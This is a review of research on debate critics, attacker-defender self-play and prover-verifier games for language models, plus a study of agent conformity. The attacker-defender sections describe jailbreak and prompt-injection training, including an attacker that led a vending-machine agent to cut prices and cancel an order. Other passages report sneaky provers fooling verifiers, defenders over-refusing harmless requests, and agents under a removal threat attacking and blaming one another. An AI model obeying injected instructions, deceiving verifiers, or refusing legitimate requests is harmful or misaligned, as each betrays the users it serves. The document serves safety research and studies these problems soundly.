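In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training without changing any weights, by generating many responses and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. The judge was a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, and each exchange's score was the probability that this model would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was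 right.

Developers could strengthen the proposer and the critic separately. Suppose solution A scores 0.9 against a typical critique but 0.2 against the strongest one, while solution B scores 0.7 against the typical critique and 0.6 against the strongest. The proposer does best with A if the critic gives a typical critique, but with B if the critic gives the strongest one. Optimising the critic therefore improves the proposer if solutions like B are correct more often than solutions like A.

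The main experiment covered 28 questions in programming, formal proofs and coloured-grid puzzles. In programming, when the proposer faced the judge alone, stronger selection made it win more often but be right less often. Adding an unoptimised critic, prompted never to concede, reduced this problem in both programming and proofs, and optimising the critic made almost no further difference. Adding a rebuttal helped with programs and puzzles but hurt with proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than adding debate.

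The average hides some differences between questions. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, apparently because it was better at finding inputs on which the program failed. Even on those questions, the judge's approval was a poor guide to the quality of the argument. Gould and colleagues show two critiques of a program that used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. The weak critique contained no failing case. According to the strong one, the formula gave 6 steps for a tree with a centre and two neighbours, when the right answer was 4. The judge's score for the program fell from 0.59 to 0.

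The formula is wrong for that case, but the critique's calculation is wrong too. The right answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The critique's conclusion happened to be true, but it was selected as the strongest because the judge believed it. The same selection process would also reward an equally confident miscalculation aimed at a correct program.

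A follow-up comment on the study separates two effects of generating more critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques gives a steadier estimate of how good a solution is, and this helped a lot. Choosing the most damaging critique added little beyond that, except in programming debates with rebuttals. A builder who generates ten critiques of each solution may therefore do better to average the ten scores than to use the lowest.

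This result conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that frozen critics did no better than none. Differences in method may explain the conflict. In Gould and colleagues' experiment, selection starts afresh with every question, so a proposer can't carry a trick from one question to the next. Reinforcement learning lets a proposer keep such tricks, so one that faces the same frozen critic thousands of times may learn what that critic always misses, and only a critic that keeps learning could learn to catch it.

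Gould and colleagues acknowledge this difference, along with others. Their debaters had no private reasoning, so critics often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, which probably made the judge less likely to believe them. Most of the results come from a judge that answered in a single word, though the programming results changed little when the judge could reason first. The sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit, and they say their results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

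The evidence on the other side is no stronger. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for their frozen critics, and Wells and colleagues did not include one. Wells and colleagues do mention forthcoming work in which a fixed critic may outperform a trained one in similar settings, which they note would weaken much of the case for debate. If this holds up, a builder could get most of the benefit from a fixed, prompted critic and would not have to stop a trained one from hacking the judge. Settling the question would take full training runs with the same proposer, judge and word limit that differ only in whether the critic can learn.

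## Training against an attacker or a dishonest prover

An attacker writes or alters what another model reads, and earns reward if that model then does something it shouldn't. It acts before the other model responds, whereas a critic in a debate comments on work the proposer has already finished. The model under attack, called the *defender*, earns reward for withstanding the attack. Some attackers look for *jailbreaks*, wordings that get a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Others look for *prompt injections*, instructions planted in a web page, e-mail or file that the model reads while working for someone else. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour.

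Similarly, a dishonest prover writes wrong solutions that look right, and a *verifier* learns to reject them. As in generative adversarial networks, each model has something new to learn as the other improves.

### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to attack itself. Their method, Self-RedTeam, repeats four steps.

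1. The model receives a request and, as attacker, rewrites it. Half of the requests are harmful and should stay harmful while becoming harder to refuse. The other half are harmless and should stay harmless while looking suspicious.
2. The same model, as defender, reads the rewritten request and replies. Neither role sees the other's private reasoning.
3. A classifier called WildGuard decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.
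4. Each role receives its reward, and a single update changes the weights they share.

The defender also answers an equal number of requests in their original wording. Its reward for the outcome is

R = h × (1 if the reply is harmless, otherwise −1) + f × (1 if refusing or answering was the right choice, otherwise −1)

and the attacker receives −R. Refusing is the right choice for a harmful request and the wrong one for a harmless request. With h and f both set to 1, the defender earns the following.

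| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Harmless request** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The harmless requests are there to stop the defender from refusing everything. If all requests were harmful, a defender that always refused would earn the maximum of 2 every time. With an even mix, it averages 1, while a defender that can tell the two kinds apart averages 2. The attacker earns an extra reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, since otherwise it could upset this balance. Both roles also earn a small reward for correct formatting, so the full payoffs don't quite sum to zero.

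Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender replies safely to every possible request. The proof uses a simpler reward: −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a refusal, and 0 or more for any other safe reply. If some request got an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would get −1. The defender could then gain by refusing everything, which gives it 0, so the game would not be at an equilibrium.

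This theorem does not rule out a useless defender. Suppose the attacker sends only requests for which refusing is the best reply. A defender that refuses everything then earns 0 and can't do better, and the attacker can't push it any lower, so this is also an equilibrium. Liu, Jiang and colleagues deal with this by constraining the defender to stay willing to answer harmless requests. They also point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. "Safe" here means only that the reward model rates the reply as safe.

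### Two models taking turns

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used separate models for the attacker and defender. They first trained the attacker alone, then alternated between updating the attacker for ten steps and the defender for ten steps, keeping the other model fixed each time. They used GRPO, an algorithm that has a model make several attempts at the same task and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

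A judge, GPT-4.1, scores each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). On a harmful request, the attack score is

A = a × (c + d) / 200

and the defender receives 1 − A. On a harmless request, the defender receives a × d / 100. Each batch for the defender contains equal numbers of both. A flat refusal that scores 0 on every scale therefore earns 1 on a harmful request and nothing on a harmless one. The attacker receives A plus a smaller reward for prompts that keep to the assigned goal, so these payoffs aren't constant-sum either.

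The attacker needs its head start because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. If nearly every attack fails, all the attempts in a group score about the same, so neither model learns much. Removing a model's safety training is not enough to make it a good attacker. Against GPT-4.1, a version of GPT-4o retrained to be unsafe achieved about 12 per cent of one benchmark's goals, while a much smaller model trained as an attacker achieved 90 per cent.

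### From one defender to many

OpenAI's attacker, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*, looks mainly for prompt injections. Its training loop has seven steps.

1. The training system picks a task, such as searching a set of documents, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses one place where the attacker may write, such as a single e-mail or search result, and a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a password.
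3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits one.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and the attacker earns 0 for these.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task.
6. The system scores whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender completed the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

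In its simplest form, the attacker's reward is

R = 1[the attack is valid] × 1[the attack reaches its goal]

while the defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing its work. Refusing everything doesn't pay, because the user's task is legitimate and a defender that stops work leaves it unfinished. Every episode thus contains its own harmless request. The two rewards are usually not opposites, since a defender can resist an attack and still fail at the task.

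In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore added defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack, so that the attacker had to probe each one for its weakness. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many of the replayed attacks failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders.

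The final attacker started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models. This training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. OpenAI then included attacks from GPT-Red in the training of GPT-5.6.

### Does the attacker need to learn?

It is still unclear whether a debate critic has to learn alongside the proposer, but Wallace and colleagues tested the equivalent question directly for attackers. They trained a smaller GPT-5-series model as a defender against a frozen attacker, a frozen one that could test its attacks first, and one that kept learning. The defender trained against the learning attacker became robust fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests.

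Self-RedTeam's results are more mixed. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, an older and fairly small model, on four public collections of attacks. The training for both trained versions also included ordinary conversations.

| | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% | 20.2% | 17.9% |
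| HarmBench | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| DAN | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.9% |

Most of the benefit of a learning attacker appears on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests, although the test used a different part of it. On HarmBench and DAN, training against fixed attacks worked just as well. The 14-billion-parameter version shows a larger gain on WildJailbreak, from 50.5 to 37.2 per cent, and a small one on HarmBench, but again none on DAN. Attackers that plan over several turns remained a serious problem. One such method succeeded on 76 per cent of its goals against the original 14-billion-parameter model and on 66 per cent after training.

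Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training the 7-billion-parameter defender against an attacker of the same size reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 85.9 to 31.7 per cent, and training it against an attacker twice as large reduced it to 21.2 per cent. On DAN, the larger attacker made little difference (24.0 per cent instead of 25.7). Their comparison with Self-RedTeam isn't reliable, because they took its scores from a third study, where attack success on DAN is 36.6 per cent instead of the 22.2 its developers report.

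Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of unfamiliar attack. They trained it on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left all agentic coding out of its robustness training. Across these tests, the model resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4 per cent succeeded. On one especially hard class of attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1.

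These are OpenAI's own figures, and most of the attacks came from the same model that supplied the training attacks. The human-written attacks from the competition are a more independent test, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. GPT-Red can also find weaknesses outside its training tasks. It attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

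### What the defender loses

Rewarding safety alone can make a model worse at ordinary conversation. Before training, a judge preferred the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to GPT-4o's in 36.9 per cent of cases, after adjusting for length. After self-play, this fell to 21.0 per cent. It fell almost as far, to 22.5 per cent, after training on fixed attacks, so the learning attacker wasn't the main cause. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues added ordinary conversations to the training, the figure rose to 38.1 per cent. This did not fully work for Llama 3.1 8B, which still fell from 24.7 to 21.4 per cent.

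Including harmless requests in training does not always prevent excessive refusal. Llama originally answered 98.4 per cent of harmless requests that looked suspicious. After self-play without private reasoning, it answered only 52.8 per cent, even though half of its training requests were harmless. Private reasoning raised this to 85.2 per cent, and adding ordinary conversations raised it to 93.6 per cent.

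Bullwinkel and colleagues say their defenders stayed useful, and scores on tests of knowledge and science reasoning stayed about the same. But the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that the defender answered fell from 99.2 per cent to 95.6 per cent with the smaller attacker and to 88.8 per cent with the larger one. The larger attacker made the defender safer but also more likely to refuse legitimate users. General knowledge tests don't measure excessive refusal, so developers have to test for it with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. GPT-5.6's robustness figures don't measure it either, though Wallace and colleagues say they tested for it separately.

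### Helpful provers, sneaky provers and verifiers

Prover-verifier games address a different problem: a solution can be right but too hard to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model became accurate, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. Paid reviewers who had 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than the model's earlier solutions.

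To keep solutions *legible*, meaning easy to check, Kirchner and colleagues had one large model play two provers. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover tries to get incorrect ones accepted. In the main experiment, the verifier was a model pretrained with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and all previous rounds.
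2. The verifier then stays fixed, while the prover starts from its original weights and practises both roles.
3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The next verifier trains on examples that include these solutions.

Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, including this one. A solution fits its role if it is correct and comes from the helpful prover, or incorrect and comes from the sneaky one. The reward is

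- s, if s is above 0 and the solution fits its role
- −s, if s is above 0 and the solution doesn't fit its role
- −1, if s is 0 or less.

A helpful prover therefore earns 0.5 for a correct solution that scores 0.5 above average, and −0.5 for an incorrect one with the same score. A correct solution that scores below average earns −1, which is less than the convincing incorrect one earns. This reward puts being convincing ahead of being right. The opposite priority worked less well, even though it seems more sensible. When Kirchner and colleagues always gave a fixed penalty for solutions that didn't fit the prover's role, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The sneaky prover needed fewer training steps to fool it in the third round than in the first. The researchers suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without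 learning to find errors.

With the original reward, the sneaky prover took longer to succeed in later rounds, and the helpful prover became more accurate. By the end, reviewers could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for reviewers to spot, but this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers think may be flawed.

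Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. A verifier that is too weak may be unable to check anything, while one that is too similar to the prover may make mistakes that the prover can predict. Kirchner and colleagues add that they may have chosen poor settings for these cases.

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss called the *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the other model.

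### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee's remedy is to give the two jobs to different models. A solver trains only to get the right answer, and its weights then stay fixed. A translator rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer even if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it receives the true answer and must argue for a different one.

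The reward resembles that of Kirchner and colleagues. Here s is the verifier's score relative to other translations of the same solution.

- Either role earns −2 for breaking its rule about the answer, or for a score that isn't above average.
- Otherwise, the sneaky role earns s.
- Otherwise, the faithful role earns s if the solver was right and −s if it was wrong.

In the game that Kim and Lee's theorem covers, the verifier commits to a strategy and the translator then gives its best response. A set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold: the faithful translator never changes the solver's answer, the verifier accepts its translations whenever that answer is right, and the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer. The proof starts from the fact that a perfect verifier would make no mistakes, so the verifier can't make any at equilibrium. If it would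 accept some wrong solution, the sneaky translator would switch to that solution and cause a mistake. A faithful translator that had changed the solver's answer would gain by restoring it.

The proof assumes a perfect verifier, but a verifier that could recognise every wrong answer, however well argued, would hardly need an explanation. For a small model, the theorem describes the goal of training but gives little reason to expect training to reach it. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem for the original game has a similar limitation, since it allows the provers to be any function from problems to solutions.

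Kim and Lee tested their version with two small, old models, with Llama 2 7B as solver and translator and Qwen2 1.5B as verifier. On 1,024 held-out problems, the trained solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time. Their own implementation of the ordinary game reached 22.3 per cent.

The translator can easily preserve the solver's accuracy because it only has to copy the answer, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time. Whether the translations are easier to check is less clear. Kim and Lee found them shorter and better structured but did not test them on people. The comparison with the ordinary game may also be unfair, because that game's prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low accuracy. A separate translation stage, which Kirchner and colleagues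 had also suggested, is still promising, but a clear translation does not necessarily show how the solver reached its answer.

### Who decides that something failed

In attacker-defender training, a grader decides whether an attack has succeeded. It may be a classifier, a language model or a program that checks for a particular action. Prover-verifier games compare the final answer with a known one.

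A faulty grader gives both players something to exploit. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly found innocent requests for which a normal reply would break the wording of a rule but not its purpose. The grader recorded a failure, so the attacker earned reward and the defender lost it for behaving sensibly. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave no reward when a defender answered an English request in a different script, because defenders could otherwise evade the judge that way. Their attack score may also encourage needless refusals, because a detailed reply that contains nothing harmful can still score 0.5 if the judge decides that it fits the harmful request.

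Grading errors matter more as the defender improves. Suppose a defender fails in 1 attack out of 1,000, while the grader wrongly reports a failure in 1 out of 100. Then about ten out of eleven recorded failures are false, even before the attacker learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. When GPT-5.6 faced the human-written attacks, the grader recorded one successful attack, which human inspection showed to be a grading error.

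Liu, Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and then scored it with WildGuard. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 44.1 per cent, slightly better than after training with WildGuard. The gains are therefore unlikely to be specific to one classifier, although two classifiers can share errors.

A wrong entry in an answer key reverses the roles for that problem. The helpful prover earns reward for defending a wrong answer, and the verifier learns to reject the right one. But the players can't add errors to the key, because nothing they write changes it. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT to their training data and accept that some of the answers may be wrong. In a preliminary check, verifiers trained on these problems did about as well as those trained on the original ones.

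Even a correct answer key covers only the final answer. If a solution contains two mistakes that cancel out, it still matches the key, and the verifier learns to accept it. Known answers are also scarce where a verifier would be most useful, such as for research plans. Prover-estimator debate replaces the key with human judgement at the end of each debate.

### Cycling and narrow attacks

A low attack success rate can mean that the defender is strong or that the attacker is stuck. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, the rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. They consider this healthy, but the rate would rise and fall in much the same way if the two sides were cycling through old strategies.

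Pairing earlier and later versions of the two models, as Kenton and colleagues did with their debaters, can show whether the models are cycling. If they are, a late attacker will do worse than an early one against some versions of the defender. OpenAI's later attackers did better than its earlier ones against almost every version. Kirchner and colleagues guarded against forgetting by keeping solutions from earlier rounds in the verifier's training data.

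An attacker can also keep winning with a single tactic. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks ended up using the same tactic, even though it started from varied requests. The attacks also often failed to preserve the original request's intent. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of attacks.

A learning defender isn't always enough to prevent this, as OpenAI's experience with a single defender shows. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers' attempts became less varied, because GRPO reinforces whatever works and doesn't reward trying something else. They tried rewarding less predictable wording, but this mostly produced new phrasings of the same few strategies and lowered attack success from 83.9 to 73.4 per cent. Another method kept the wording from becoming too predictable but didn't change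 the main strategy. They suspect that their defender remained relatively weak on DAN because the attacks were so narrow. They suggest rewarding new strategies or adding attacks from outside sources, but did not test either.

Their experience also suggests when to stop. They saved the defender once the attack score had levelled off, because further training might only fit it more closely to the attacker's few remaining strategies. A builder who sees the score level off should therefore sort recent attacks by strategy before concluding that the defender is robust. Measuring variety in wording isn't enough, since an attacker can phrase the same trick in many ways.

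## Keeping prompted agents from giving in to one another

In many deployed groups of agents, the payoffs aren't opposed. The builder gives each agent a role in its prompt, such as author or reviewer, and lets the agents discuss the work. No agent loses anything by conceding, so a disagreement lasts only as long as the prompts and the models' tendencies sustain it. If the agents also gain nothing by agreeing, the danger is that they will give in to one another, rather than collude.

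### How disagreement disappears

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, two or three agents answered multiple-choice questions separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own over five rounds. The agents were copies of Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or a mixture of the two. Among the questions on which the agents first disagreed and at least one was right, the paper's *disagreement collapse rate* is the share on which they did not all finish with the right answer. It therefore includes disagreements they never resolved. A second measure, the *negative agreement rate*, is how often an individual agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement.

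Pairs of agents did badly. Two Llamas had a collapse rate of 86 per cent on common-sense questions and were slightly less accurate than one Llama alone (83.7 against 85.0 per cent). With three Llamas, the collapse rate was 49 per cent. On harder questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, going from two Qwens to three cut the collapse rate from 63 to 32 per cent and raised accuracy from 66.6 to 72.1 per cent.

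A third agent probably helps because it can give the right answer a majority, while two agents that disagree are always tied. But the paper compares the groups with a single agent, not with three agents that vote without talking, so some or all of the gain could come from the vote.

Adding a judge to the pair of Qwen models cut the collapse rate on common-sense questions from 82 to 41 per cent. This drop is less impressive than it looks, because the judge has to pick an answer, so every disagreement gets resolved, and a judge picking at random between one right and one wrong answer would fail only half the time.

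The researchers also wrote eight prompts that ranged from "troublemaker", which told the agent to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, to "peacemaker", which told it to please the others even if that made it less accurate. They tried many combinations of these prompts, and groups did worst when all the agents were very agreeable. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points.

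The best groups often mixed agreeable and stubborn agents, and the paper recommends such mixtures, but the evidence for this is weak. For two Qwens, the best of 45 combinations scored 83.9 per cent on common-sense questions, compared with 83.6 per cent without any such prompt, and the best of 45 will usually show a small gain by luck. For one Qwen and one Llama, the best combination was two troublemakers. The safer lesson is to avoid a group of peacemakers. Changing the judge's prompt in the same way made little difference.

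### Revising together or alone

An agent can improve its answer by reconsidering the question, even without comments from other agents. *The Cost of Consensus* separates this effect from the effect of discussion, using groups of ten copies of one small model. All ten agents answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the discussion condition, each agent read the other nine agents' reasoning before revising. In a second condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third, it also saw reasoning about unrelated problems, to test the effect of a longer prompt alone. The most common final answer counted as the group's answer.

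| Task | Model | Discussion | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Mathematics | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Science and logic | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Science and logic | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Science and logic | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

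Qwen solved slightly more of the mathematics problems by revising alone than through discussion, which used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens. Discussion would look like a great success to a builder who compared it only with Qwen's single first attempt, which solved 25.6 per cent of the problems. Discussion was significantly worse than the better of the two alternatives for Qwen and Ministral, but the differences for Llama could be due to chance.

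The paper describes three ways discussion fails. The first is conformity, where agents adopt their peers' most common answer. The reported rate reaches 85.5 per cent, but this seems to include agents that already held that answer. When the peers were discussing unrelated four-option questions, the rate was still about 25 per cent, which is how often answers would match by chance. The rate also combines cases where the majority was right with cases where it was wrong.

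The second is fragility, where reading other agents' reasoning disrupts an agent's own. Ministral abandoned correct answers to mathematics problems 70 per cent of the time after reading its peers' reasoning. Its agents agreed with each other less after discussion than after revising alone, so they weren't simply following the majority. In 100 of 300 trials, the group failed after discussion but succeeded when its agents revised alone. In 56 of those 100, most of the agents had started with the right answer.

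In the third, which the paper calls consensus collapse, some agents still have the right answer but are outvoted. After Ministral agents discussed mathematics problems, at least one agent was right in 53.0 per cent of cases, but the group was right in only 20.7 per cent. But this gap is a poor measure of how much harm discussion does. On science and logic questions, the gap for Llama was 24 points after discussion and 42 after revising alone, even though revising alone gave slightly better group answers. Ten agents that think separately produce a wider range of answers, so the right one is more likely to be among them.

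The agents' stated confidence couldn't help decide who should yield, because between 78 and 96 per cent of first answers, depending on the model, came with the maximum confidence of 100, whether or not they were right. Showing each agent two peers instead of nine never raised accuracy above that of agents revising alone.

Cut-off replies can also look like peer pressure. When the experimenters limited replies to 350 tokens on the science and logic questions, Ministral trailed by 26 points after discussion, and most of its replies hit the limit before stating an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 3 points.

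### Deference and justified changes of mind

Suppose one agent says that 2100 is a leap year and another objects that it isn't, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The first agent is right to give in. If it had held the correct answer and dropped it because two peers disagreed, the group's records would show the same kind of convergence. An agent may also change its answer independently of its peers.

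*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases. Five copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. For 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate conditions: without seeing its peers' answers, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers with reasoning.

Agents changed 37 per cent of their answers without any information about their peers. When they saw their peers' answers, they switched to one of them in 960 (29.3 per cent) of the cases where they had previously kept their own. Of these changes, 295 went from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another, so it would be misleading to count every change as harmful deference.

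Seeing the reasoning didn't make agents' changes of answer more reliable. Another 487 agents resisted answers shown alone but gave in after reading the arguments for them, and slightly more of these agents went from right to wrong (166) than from wrong to right (146). In a separate test on cases chosen because agents seemed likely to give in, Hao and colleagues showed agents a wrong answer either alone or with a plausible false argument. GPT-4o accepted the wrong answer 64 per cent of the time without the argument and 87 per cent with it. For the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the argument raised the rate from 20 to 37 per cent.

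An agent's accuracy depended heavily on how many of its peers were right. In a constructed test, an agent with four peers was right 14 per cent of the time if one peer had the right answer, 61 per cent if two did, and 89 per cent if three did. In real groups, almost half of the agents that started wrong and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone had no peer with the right answer, so they had little chance to improve.

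On the disputed questions, individual agents were more accurate after discussion with full reasoning than after reconsidering alone (45.9 against 42.2 per cent). Compared with private reconsideration, discussion corrected 107 majority answers but made another 107 wrong, so majority-vote accuracy over all 4,900 questions was 77.35 per cent with both methods. Discussion used 57 per cent more tokens.

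Hao and colleagues then tried a prompt that encouraged independent thinking. It raised accuracy by 14.6 points among agents that were right but likely to give in. Picking out those agents required the true answers, which a deployed system doesn't have. When they instead picked the 20% of agents most likely to change their answers for any reason, harmful changes fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably improve. A general instruction to stand firm protects wrong answers along with right ones. Making agreement depend on something an agent can check is more useful. Qiu and Gill, for example, required a reviewer to cite code before dismissing a critic's concern.

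Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) applied the same kind of accounting to whole groups in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. A *collapse* occurs when a group of three copies of a model starts with a correct majority and ends with a wrong one, and a *correction* is the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but Llama's groups lost 8.5 per cent of their correct majorities and Sonnet's lost only 2.2 per cent. The rate of revision is therefore a poor warning sign of collapse.

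Ignoring the discussion and keeping the first majority prevents collapses but also discards corrections. Li, Liu and Yuen calculated that in 6,525 discussions among locally run models, this rule would have prevented 251 collapses and discarded 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. A narrower rule, which restores the first majority only if the majority changes in the first round, did better on a separate set of 1,255 discussions with many collapses, preventing 74 collapses and losing 56 corrections. Whether such a rule helps depends on how often a particular group collapses, which a builder can measure on questions with known answers.

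Models that reason before answering show the same pattern. In groups of gpt-oss-20b answering 2,000 questions, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium reduced collapses from 43 to 33 and corrections from 78 to 49.

These experiments seem to contradict *The Cost of Consensus*. In 12 settings, Li, Liu and Yuen found that agents revising privately did between 1.4 and 4.8 points worse than agents in discussion. But their scoring counts every tie as a wrong answer, and three agents that don't talk are more likely to give three different answers. If each tied group instead earns its expected score from a random choice, private revision ranges from 1.6 points worse than discussion to 0.4 points better. With ten agents, *The Cost of Consensus* broke ties by adding up the agents' stated confidence. A small group that revises privately therefore needs a good rule for ties, and some of the apparent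 value of discussion may come from breaking them.

### When agents compete too hard

A builder whose agents give in too easily may be tempted to raise the stakes. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told agents that they were in a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. They also told the agents that completing the task came first. The groups included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers compared these debates with an ordinary multi-agent discussion without the threat.

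The table shows the results for groups of four. For the search questions, the quality score is the share of responses that contained the right answer. For the two open-ended tasks, it is the average truthfulness of the agents' factual claims, which a language model rated against search results. Another language model scored the agents' conduct for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery, and higher scores mean worse conduct.

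| Task | Measure | Ordinary discussion | Survival threat | Threat and neutral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Quality | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Bad conduct | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Quality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Bad conduct | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Quality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | Bad conduct | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat did the most harm on tasks with no single right answer. The agents boasted, attacked each other and made more false claims, and their essays strayed from the assigned subject much more often. Accuracy on search questions fell by a small amount, and Ma and colleagues give no significance test for the drop.

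The neutral judge commented on correctness, clarity and novelty after every round. Conduct improved on all three tasks, and answers on the open-ended tasks regained some of the factual quality they had lost, but accuracy on search questions halved. Ma and colleagues suggest that the comments discouraged the guesses that a difficult search requires.

A biased judge, which praised or criticised agents according to who they were, provoked flattery. Letting the agents vote on the worst proposal reduced bad conduct overall, but as rounds passed and agents were eliminated, the remaining agents voted more aggressively and increasingly blamed others to save themselves.

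The prompt combined a zero-sum contest with a threat of removal, and the experiment did not test the two separately, so these results don't prove that opposed payoffs are harmful in themselves. Elasky and colleagues' milder prompt, under which a critic lost by objecting to a correct answer, helped several judges. A builder who wants persistent critics should probably make their success depend on the accuracy of their objections, without threatening to remove them.

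### Assigned and sincere dissent

Another option is to appoint a dissenter. Psychologists have tested this on people by comparing sincere dissenters with people playing devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant read arguments about a compensation case that seemed to come from other people but were all written in advance by the experimenters. Two of the others agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. A third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. The dissenting arguments were identical, but in some cases the participant believed they were the third person's real opinion, and in others that the experimenter had asked for them.

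*Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?* reports that, in an experiment with these three conditions, sincere dissent produced a larger share of original thoughts, more consideration of the opposite position and more change of opinion. The devil's advocate led people to think of more support for what they already believed.

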